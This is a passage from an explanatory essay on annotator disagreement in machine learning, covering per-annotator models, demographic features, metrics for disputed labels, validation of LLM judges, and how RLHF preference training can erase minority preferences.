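| Natural language inference | 500 | 4 | One or more of three labels | 0.124 | 0.345 |

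For irony, the error is the share of wrong answers. For sarcasm and paraphrases, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, as a fraction of the scale. The inference items come from VariErr NLI, in which annotators explained their labels, and the paraphrase dataset also includes explanations. The leading systems on both datasets used these explanations, which few other datasets have.

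*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second overall, which used only ten of the annotator's earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers chose either answers to items similar to the new one or a set with roughly the annotator's usual mix of labels. With GPT-4o, the model used for the submitted results, similar items gave a slightly lower error for irony (0.294 against 0.300), while the usual mix gave a slightly lower error for sarcasm (0.172 against 0.175). To predict the share of annotators giving each answer, the researchers counted the answers predicted for all of an item's annotators.

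The models learned some annotators' habits. One annotator of the paraphrases often chose 0 for unrelated questions where others chose negative numbers. The models tended to predict 0 for that annotator too, but never for two others who rarely used it. The models did worse on items that looked simple. In one exchange, somebody recalls when a few small coins could pay for a day's living, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most, but not all, annotators found the reply ironic, and Ignatev and colleagues give it as an example of the models' tendency to predict unanimous agreement where people differ.

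Opt-ICL, the system that won overall, put as many of an annotator's past answers into the prompt as possible. Its developers had also trained their language model on more than 40 other datasets with annotator disagreements, and then on the competition's own data. When they removed the past answers, the system did much worse on all four datasets. Removing age, gender and other background information made almost no difference.

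On irony, even this system got only 27 more answers right per 1,000 than the rule of always giving the most frequent answer. No other system was significantly better than that rule. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm dataset had more annotators, who gave fewer answers each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), yet systems beat the rule there by a wider margin. The irony dataset's nine languages may also have contributed. Ignatev and colleagues attribute the poor irony results of two other models they tried, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1, to weak support for some of those languages. All these models are now old, and newer ones may imitate annotators better.

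The three systems that predicted shares best all did so by first predicting each annotator's answer. But on the irony data, a system that used no information about annotators tied with Opt-ICL for first place in predicting shares. A team that only needs to know how many people would object may therefore do just as well with soft labels.

Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore measure how well systems predict these annotators' answers to new items, but not how well they would predict the answers of people with no labels in the training data.

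### What age, gender and education add

If background information could replace past answers, a team could predict the judgements of people who had never labelled anything. Suppose again that 60 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older people would call comment 2 toxic, and that the two groups are the same size. Predicting "not toxic" for everyone is wrong for 40 percent of people. Predicting "toxic" for younger people and "not toxic" for older people lowers this to 30 percent, but is still wrong for 40 percent of the younger group.

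The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups. We would commit it if we concluded that a particular young person finds the comment toxic because most young people do. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, yet immigrants were on average less literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

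In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding group membership improves a model that already has an output layer for each annotator. They used 111,780 toxicity judgements by 5,002 Americans, about 22 per person. They inserted a layer for each group, such as one for women and one for men, between the shared network and the annotators' output layers. A larger network might do better for reasons unrelated to gender, so they also trained a version with people randomly assigned to groups of the same sizes.

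For women's answers, the score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with layers for gender and 62.4 with random groups. The researchers found no significant differences for age, education or sexual orientation either. They suggest that a model trained on people's own answers may already have learned what their group membership would add. But they tested only one attribute at a time, and the comments covered toxicity in general. They expect larger benefits for texts about the annotators' own groups, since earlier research found that LGBTQ people, for example, tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic.

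*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later combined the attributes, using 147,297 answers by 2,614 annotators to five tasks: rating texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3, an open language model, to predict each answer from the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an arbitrary identifier for the annotator, or the text with both the attributes and the identifier. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

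For annotators who also appeared in the training data, the four attributes improved predictions a little on all five tasks, and identifiers improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the identifiers made no substantial difference. The identifiers helped most on texts that annotators disagreed about. For annotators who weren't in the training data, neither attributes nor identifiers improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. This is unsurprising for identifiers, because a new identifier contains no information about how the person judges texts. But if the model had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to judge politeness, it should have been able to apply that to an older woman with a degree who wasn't in the training data.

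To explain this, the researchers compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who shared a common one. In the intimacy data, only one annotator was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school. In the sentiment data, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education. The attributes improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique combinations and brought no consistent gain for those with common ones. The model was apparently using rare combinations to identify individual annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. This could explain some of the difference, but not why the benefit disappeared for new annotators.

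Other studies have found demographics more useful. One team in the LeWiDi competition, which trained its model on the competition's data instead of prompting it with examples, reported that nationality and ethnicity in particular improved the model. Another team found that background information helped most on the datasets with few annotators. These had only four each, so age, gender, nationality and education could easily have identified individual annotators there too.

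A 2023 result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein is harder to explain in this way. Adding demographics improved their predictions of individual ratings, but adding identifiers made the predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues leave open whether the datasets or the designs explain the conflict. Perhaps identifiers help only when each person has given enough answers to learn from, whereas attributes let the model combine the answers of many people. Jury learning, a method that predicts the votes of a chosen panel, also gained from group information, but the gain was shown only against a model of merged labels, so it doesn't show whether groups add anything to a person's own answers.

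For now, a team that wants to predict a new annotator's judgements should first collect a small set of that person's answers. Ten were enough for a language model to pick up some of an annotator's habits. If the team can't get any answers, it can use group averages as a rough starting point, provided that the groups differ on the texts being labelled and the team reports how often the predictions are wrong for individuals.

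### Dissenters and slips

Annotator models should be most useful for people whose answers the majority vote discards. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues reported in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026) that these people's answers are the hardest to predict. They tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms included several language models with separate output layers, methods like those that recommend films from past ratings, and simple averages. They held back 5 percent of the answers in each dataset and measured how well each algorithm predicted them for each annotator.

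For every annotator, they also computed how often other people who labelled the same item gave a different answer. In the table of five comments, D disagrees with three of the four others on comments 2 and 3 and with one on comment 5, so D's average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.35. E has the same score, A and B have 0.25, and C has 0.40. They then used a regression to relate these scores to the algorithms' errors.

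For each increase of one standard deviation in disagreement, squared error was higher by 0.025 times the square of the scale's range, or 0.4 on a five-point scale. Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. Carelessness could also explain their data and would be less troubling. Careless annotators often disagree with others, and they are hard to predict because their answers follow no pattern. C has the highest disagreement score in the table, ahead of D and E, but may have hit the wrong key. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare dissenters who give the same answers when asked again with dissenters who don't.

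Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected worse predictions for people who gave fewer labels, but found no significant penalty (p = 0.158). This seems to contradict the GoEmotions results, where annotators with few labels apparently limited the model's performance. The two findings may be compatible, because the newer one is an average over many designs, and some of these, such as predicting the mean of other people's answers to the same item, don't depend on how much an annotator has labelled. The newer study also compared people within a dataset and didn't test the effect of removing labels, so it doesn't show that a team could collect fewer answers from everybody without losing accuracy.

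On some datasets, the mean of other annotators' answers to an item predicted a person's answer better than every other algorithm. This is a reason to be wary of elaborate models, but the mean exists only for items that somebody has already labelled, so it can't replace a model that predicts answers for new comments. The researchers didn't prompt large language models with past answers, because it cost too much and didn't improve results in early trials.

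C's answer to comment 5 is also a problem for training. The simple model with one score per comment and one adjustment per annotator can match all 25 answers. It does so if the scores of comments 1 to 5 are 8, 0, 0, −4 and 3, and the adjustments are −2 for A and B, +2 for D and E, and −5 for C. Every total is then positive where the annotator answered "toxic" and negative otherwise. For example, C's total for comment 5 is 3 − 5 = −2.

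To match that one answer, the model has to treat C as far more tolerant than A and B. That is correct if C really is more tolerant, but if C slipped, the model has memorised a mistake and will repeat it. For a new comment with a score of 4, it would predict an 88 percent chance that A answers "toxic" and only a 27 percent chance that C does, although without the slip the two would have given identical answers to all five comments. Larger networks can memorise such answers more easily because they have many more weights to adjust.

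Matching every answer is therefore the wrong goal, and a model cannot achieve it on new answers anyway. Annotators in *Consistency is Key* contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Suppose each person has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it with probability *r*. Two of that person's answers to the same question then agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which equals 0.75 when *r* is about 0.85. Even a model that always predicted the usual answer would be wrong about 15 percent of the time.

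If the team can ask C about comment 5 again, it may be able to correct the label before training. Otherwise, it can add to the loss a penalty that grows as an annotator's adjustment moves away from the average. One unusual answer will then shift the predictions for C only slightly. If C keeps calling similar comments harmless, those answers will outweigh the penalty, and the model will learn that C is more tolerant than the others.

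## Testing a model when there is no single right answer

In the table of five comments, a model that answers 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 scores 100 percent against the majority labels but only 80 percent against the annotators' individual answers, because it differs from 5 of those 25 answers. No model that gives one answer per comment can score higher against the individual answers, because the majority label already matches as many annotators as possible on each comment.

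Two models with the same accuracy against the majority can also differ greatly in how many of the annotators' answers they match. Suppose one model departs from the majority on comments 2 and 3, and another on comments 1 and 4, so both are 60 percent accurate. The first matches 18 of the 25 answers, because two annotators agree with it on each of comments 2 and 3. The second matches only 10, because all five annotators disagree with it on comments 1 and 4.

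The 80 percent ceiling doesn't apply to an annotator model, because it can answer "toxic" for D and "not toxic" for A. The ceiling may also be too low. If C mislabelled comment 5 by accident, a model that answers "toxic" loses credit for disagreeing with a label that C would change.

### Scoring against stable opinions

To avoid penalising a model for annotators' slips, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, score it against each annotator's *primary label*. This is the person's usual answer to the item, the one they would give most often if asked many times. Nobody can observe primary labels directly, so the researchers estimate them in four steps, given here for a yes-or-no question:

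1. Estimate the flip rate *p*, the probability that an answer differs from the annotator's primary label. If people contradict themselves at a rate *r*, then *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2, by the same reasoning that turned a 25 percent rate of self-contradiction into a 15 percent error rate for annotator models.
2. Correct the observed shares. If a share *s* of annotators answered "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*), kept between 0 and 1.
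3. Draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares to make a new test set.
4. Compare the model's answer with each of the ten labels, using any ordinary measure.

People probably flip more often on contested items, so Gordon and colleagues estimate the flip rate separately for items with similar votes. In a large toxicity dataset, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time on comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators had called toxic. This gives a flip rate of 17.6 percent. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65 percent.

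If the same flip rate applied to all five comments in the table, the "toxic" share would fall from 0.40 to 0.35 for comments 2 and 3 and rise from 0.80 to 0.96 for comment 5. The ceiling would rise from 80 to 85 percent. The correction would remove nearly all of C's dissent but leave most of the dissent by D and E. However, it uses only the number of dissenters, so it would shrink C's dissent by the same amount even if C had given the same answer ten times.

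Gordon and colleagues measured performance on the toxicity dataset with ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best published model had reached 0.95 against merged labels. Against the estimated primary labels, an "oracle" that always gives the majority answer reached only 0.73.

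Those two figures come from different models, but the drop was similar within a single model. A neural network with a popular public design fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall, the share of "toxic" labels that it matched, fell from 0.83 to 0.50. The oracle did much better on tasks with clearer answers. Its accuracy was 99.7 percent on the meanings of words and 91.1 percent on the CIFAR-10H pictures, compared with 62.6 percent on the credibility of articles.

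No classifier could beat the oracle's accuracy, but one could beat its ROC AUC, which depends on how a model ranks the comments. Gordon and colleagues treat both as upper limits. The oracle gives only two different scores, so it ties comments 2 and 4. On the 25 answers in the table, its ROC AUC is 0.80, while a model that outputs the annotators' shares gets 0.88. A toxicity model that ranked comments by how many people object to them could therefore achieve a ROC AUC above 0.73.

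The method also assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions and that primary labels are stable over time, and the result describes a platform's users only if the annotators resemble them. A team can't fully check these assumptions. Many datasets have no repeated answers, so for these Gordon and colleagues estimate the flip rate from how well a method used in recommender systems reproduces each annotator's answers. On the toxicity data, using this estimate raised the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.81, so the choice of estimate matters a good deal.

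They validated the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent answer in each case as the primary label. Starting from one answer per person, the correction brought measured accuracy 27 percent closer to its value on the primary labels and ROC AUC 36 percent closer, so most of the error remained.

### Distances between predicted and observed shares

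Gordon and colleagues designed their score for systems that must make one decision, such as whether to remove a comment. They point out that a model can perfectly predict the share of annotators who chose each label and still lead to decisions that many users reject. A team that wants to predict the shares themselves needs to measure how far the model's predictions are from the actual shares.

Four common measures give the following results for comment 2, where the observed share is 0.4. In each case, lower is better.

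| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Cross-entropy is the loss used in training. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares of each label. If a model predicts "not toxic" with certainty, but 40% of the labels are "toxic" and 60% are "not toxic", the distance is |0 − 0.4| + |1 − 0.6| = 0.8. The Brier score adds up the squares of the same differences.

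The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the distance it moves. Here, a share of 0.4 has to move one step, from "not toxic" to "toxic". With two answers and a step of 1, the Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance, so the two rank models identically. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) calls them exactly equivalent when there are two answers, but this is true only of the rankings.

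Manhattan and Wasserstein distance can give different results on rating scales. In one item from the LeWiDi competition, somebody says "hi!" and gets the reply "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm as 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. If one model predicts that everyone will answer 4 and another that everyone will answer 6, both have the maximum Manhattan distance of 2. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, because 6 is further than 4 from the annotators' ratings. The organisers, Leonardelli and colleagues, therefore used Wasserstein for ratings and Manhattan for categories.

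Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. For questions with two answers, Rizzi and colleagues found the Manhattan distance and the Euclidean distance (the square root of the Brier score) more suitable, but they warned that the measures they examined have limitations when there are more than two.

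Cross-entropy can mislead because its lowest possible value differs between comments. A prediction of 0.4 has a loss of 0.67 on comment 2, where it is exactly right, but only 0.51 on comment 4, which nobody called toxic. The KL divergence avoids this problem, but it is also infinite for the prediction in the first row, so one such overconfident prediction would make a model's average infinite, even over thousands of comments.

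The Manhattan distance has a different weakness: a model can improve its expected score by reporting probabilities other than the ones it has estimated. Measures that don't allow this, such as the Brier score, are called *proper scoring rules*. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that mean absolute error, which is the Manhattan distance up to a constant factor, is not one. If 10 percent of a population would call a comment toxic, for example, five randomly chosen annotators will all call it harmless 59 percent of the time, so a model minimises its expected Manhattan distance by predicting 0 instead of 0.1. With small panels, the measure favours models that ignore rare objections.

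The same paper shows this on real emotion labels by raising a model's probabilities to different powers. The Brier score was best at a power of 0.93, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Mean absolute error was best at 2.16, which turns a probability of 0.4 into 0.14.

A model can also do well on disputed items without recognising that they are disputed. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that predictions close to 0.5 everywhere score well where annotators are split. On comments 2 and 3, a constant 0.5 has a Manhattan distance of 0.2, against 0.8 for a model that is certain of the majority answer. Over all five comments, the constant prediction does worse, averaging 0.6 against 0.4. To check whether a model is uncertain about the items that annotators dispute, the paper adds a rank correlation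 between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement.

Researchers have found that the ranking of models changes with the measure, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* argues against treating any one measure as best for every purpose. The Brier score is a sensible default for a team that needs a single number to score predicted shares. It is proper and never infinite, but it ignores the order of ratings. The size of the panel limits what any of these measures can detect.

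### Errors for each annotator and group

Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions of individual annotators' answers by averaging the errors within each item and then across items. A team can use the same predictions to calculate the model's error rate for each annotator and see whose answers the model gets wrong most often.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
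| Majority answer for everyone | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Same, but "toxic" for comments 2 and 3 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| One set of answers for A, B and C, another for D and E | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The average error depends on who is in the test set. If 80 annotators answered like A and 20 like D, the majority model's average error would fall from 20 to 8 percent, but it would still be wrong 40 percent of the time for people like D. A team should therefore report the error for the worst-served group beside the average.

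The worst group's score needs a margin of error, because some group will always score lowest. If a model served 13 groups equally well and each group's score had a standard error of 3 percentage points, chance alone would typically put the lowest score about 5 points below the average. The team can check the result by testing the same group again on new items.

### What radiologists can score

When experts disagree, even a good expert will score poorly against the majority label. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for 12 findings, and their majority vote became the label. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays, so the researchers could score these three against the labels as they would score a model.

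If another radiologist chooses the majority answer as often as the five did, their expected accuracy equals the share of votes for that answer, which is 100 percent after a unanimous vote and 60 percent after a 3–2 vote. The three radiologists came close to this, averaging 95 percent accuracy on unanimous cases and 63 percent on 3–2 cases. On 100 cases with an expected accuracy of 60 percent, the chance of scoring 80 percent or more is about 1 in 60,000.

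Disputed cases can therefore make a weak model seem as good as an expert. The table compares the radiologists' average F1 on two of the findings with that of Gemini 3, which has since been superseded.

| Finding | Radiologists who chose the majority answer | X-rays | F1 of the other radiologists | F1 of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
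| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

For support devices, the model appears slightly better than the radiologists where the panel was split and is far worse where it was unanimous. For enlarged hearts, the overall scores were nearly equal (0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for the model), but the model's F1 was only 0.35 on the unanimous X-rays. Only six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few false alarms were enough to bring the score down that far. The model's accuracy on all 162 was 91 percent, against 98 percent for the radiologists.

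Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80 percent. They also recommend reporting the number of cases and the share of positive cases at each level. This is good advice, and it requires no extra labelling if the team has kept the votes.

A model can, however, score higher than another expert would be expected to. Suppose 60 percent of all radiologists would report a finding on each of many similar X-rays. The majority of five radiologists would report it on 68 percent of the X-rays. A sixth radiologist would match that majority on 54 percent of them, while a model that always reports the finding would match it on 68 percent. The model would score higher without detecting anything that the radiologist missed.

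The same caution applies to an older measure from medical imaging. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues compare a model's predictions with those of individual experts, allowing for how much the experts disagree with one another. They report that their models exceeded even the best human experts in two datasets. In the table of five comments, the majority model disagrees with 20 percent of the annotators' answers, while two annotators disagree with each other 32 percent of the time. So a model that just predicts the most common answer can agree with the annotators more than they agree with one another.

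### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to rate another's replies for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity, which is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". To validate the judge, they usually have people rate some of the same replies, merge those ratings into one label per reply, and count how often the judge's rating matches that label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. The problem begins when the human ratings are collected, because each rater must pick one answer even if they find several reasonable.

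Suppose 100 people rate a reply. Twenty would accept only "toxic", 30 would accept only "not toxic", and 50 would accept either. If 40 of those 50 choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, the recorded ratings are 30 "toxic" and 70 "not toxic".

The team now tests two judges by asking each for a rating many times. Judge 1 finds each answer reasonable exactly as often as people do, but it picks "toxic" whenever it finds both answers reasonable, so 70 percent of its ratings are "toxic". Judge 2 never finds both answers reasonable and picks "toxic" 30 percent of the time. Compared with the recorded ratings, judge 2 looks perfect and judge 1 looks poor.

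The verdict is reversed if the platform blocks replies that at least half of people would accept as "toxic". Seventy of the 100 people would accept that label, so the platform should block the reply. Judge 1 would accept "toxic" 70 percent of the time and so would also block the reply, while judge 2 would let it through.

Nobody could discover this from the recorded ratings, because two shares aren't enough to work out how many people belong to each of three groups. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. Alternatively, a team can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. An "unsure" option wouldn't serve the same purpose, since a rater may be sure that both answers are reasonable.

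The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. The usual validation selected judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with the fuller ratings, though the typical loss was smaller. The paper's statistical model assumes that everyone who finds the same answers reasonable picks between them in the same way, which may not hold if cautious people tend to pick "toxic".

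### Can a model replace an annotator?

A model judge's agreement with the majority label is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do, so two tests from 2025 compare the model with human annotators. In the Alternative Annotator Test, researchers leave out each annotator in turn and check whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. In the Statistical Turing Test, they check whether agreement in a panel stays about the same when the model replaces one person. Both tests require the same annotators to label every item.

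*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. The program draws a random sample of items and three human answers for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and the mixed panel, and repeats the procedure several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the repetitions, the mixed panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha) is at most 10 percent higher than the human panel's. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.36, the mixed panel's must be at least about 0.30.

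The researchers tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets each. The models passed in 35 percent of the 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47 percent when the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods. Trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck, so 35 percent is the safer estimate. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed.

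The CIFAR-10H pictures have independent labels, which can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is strong support for using the test on a task with right answers.

On a question of opinion, a model can pass the test by giving the majority's answer. If the majority model replaced D in the table of five comments, Fleiss' kappa would rise from 0.36 to 0.51, and one of the two objections to comments 2 and 3 would disappear. The model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt. Omar and colleagues suggest that a model that raises agreement may be a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. That makes sense for pictures of animals, but in a survey of opinion, higher agreement could mean that the model's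 labels have hidden a real difference. For such cases, they offer a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much.

A pass also means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human annotators fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when that alpha is at least 0.2.

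DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations labelled for safety, is just at that threshold. Four models passed the test against its whole pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. The other three, Gemini-3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx annotators. A failure doesn't prove that a model serves a group badly, because a model also fails when the data are too uncertain to support a pass. But a team that had tested only the whole pool would have had no reason to collect more answers from Latinx annotators before replacing any annotators with a model.

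## The same choice in the preference data that train chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of annotators, who read a message and two possible replies and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of someone asking who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second reply, which was correct. Other pairs have no right answer, such as a long and a short reply to someone wondering whether to give a gold or a silver necklace.

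In these datasets, each item is a pair of replies, and the label is the annotator's choice between them. Many pairs have only one annotator, so a majority vote is impossible. The usual training method still merges different people's answers.

### From choices to one score

A reward model takes in a message and a reply and outputs a number, the reply's score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply X to reply Y:

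P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of X − score of Y))).

The loss is again cross-entropy, so if 60 percent of people prefer X, the best prediction is 0.6 and the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The formula doesn't include the annotator. The gap is 0.41 whether everyone leans slightly towards X and chooses it 60 percent of the time, or 60 people always want X and 40 always want Y. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's identity, "hidden context".

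A reward model trained on every choice can keep the 60 percent, as a soft label does. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The 60 percent then becomes 100 percent, and widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss.

### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

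The developers then train the chatbot to give replies with high scores. They subtract a penalty from the score for departing from how the chatbot answered before, because a chatbot trained on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty is a weight, β, times the KL divergence between the chatbot's new and old probability distributions over replies.

Suppose that the chatbot can give only X or Y and starts by giving each half the time. If *p* is its new share of X, training maximises

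0.41 × *p* − β × [*p* × ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)].

The slope is zero when ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.41/β. With β = 0.1, the odds of X are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives X about 98 percent of the time. It would give X 60 percent of the time only with β = 1. A 51 percent majority would become 60 percent with β = 0.1, and 100 percent with no penalty.

The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave X before training. If it had given X only 1 percent of the time, it would end up giving X 37 percent of the time, although most people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that both distortions remain even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, "preference collapse". Their remedy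 replaces the usual penalty with a reward for varied replies, chosen so that the chatbot that scores best gives X exactly 60 percent of the time. On two small, old language models, it reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent.

Matching the shares isn't obviously better for users, though. If the chatbot has no information about who is asking, replying with X 98 percent of the time gives about 60 percent of users the reply they prefer. Replying with X 60 percent of the time does so for only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To do better than 60 percent, the chatbot would need some information about the user. Varied replies make more sense when people use the chatbot to learn what opinions exist.

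### The Borda count

With more than two replies, each reply's score has to summarise many comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank replies by their *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer a reply to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. At the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a reply with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

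Suppose A, B and C rank three replies X, Y, Z from best to worst, while D and E rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X beats each of the others by three votes to two, but Y gets the highest score, 0.31 above X. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities for the replies, the chatbot would give Y about 95 percent of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the Borda count's known failings that it can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. X would have won if the developers had left out Z, which nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies of a reply can shift the scores in a similar way, and chatbots produce many near-copies.

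Y may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours widely acceptable replies, at the risk of favouring bland ones. A majority vote on each pair before fitting would put X first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that the usual method follows pairwise majorities if only one person labels each pair. This is a weak defence of the method where people disagree, because the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice.

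The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A and B pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 50 percent and their favourite, X, would win.

### Slight preferences and serious harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about a different problem, which arises even with two replies. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for students from low-income families, but a poorer student may depend on that information.

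Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and would rate a reply 60 out of 100 with the grant information and 62 without it. The rest would rate it 90 with the information and 10 without. The average rating is 66 with the information and about 52 without. But 80 percent of users choose the reply without it, so the fitted gap favours that reply by ln 4 = 1.39. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either reply would end up mentioning the grant about once in a million replies.

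Choices between replies don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone, however many there are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as *distortion*, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that the trained chatbot achieves. Here it is about 66/52, or 1.3. Asking for ratings would help, but one person may give a 90 where another who cares just as much gives a 70, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

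They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, and a large variance suggests that people judge the reply by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with the instructions hidden from the model. When given messages designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25 percent of them. A model that predicted a probability for each possible score did so for 32 percent when they used its average score, but for only 13 percent when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. It was slightly worse than the ordinary model at recognising helpful replies to harmless messages (66 against 68 percent).

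The gain therefore came from being cautious about disputed replies. This caution wouldn't necessarily help the poorer students, because the distribution comes from the same choices and can't reliably show which side has more at stake.

### Why people choose different replies

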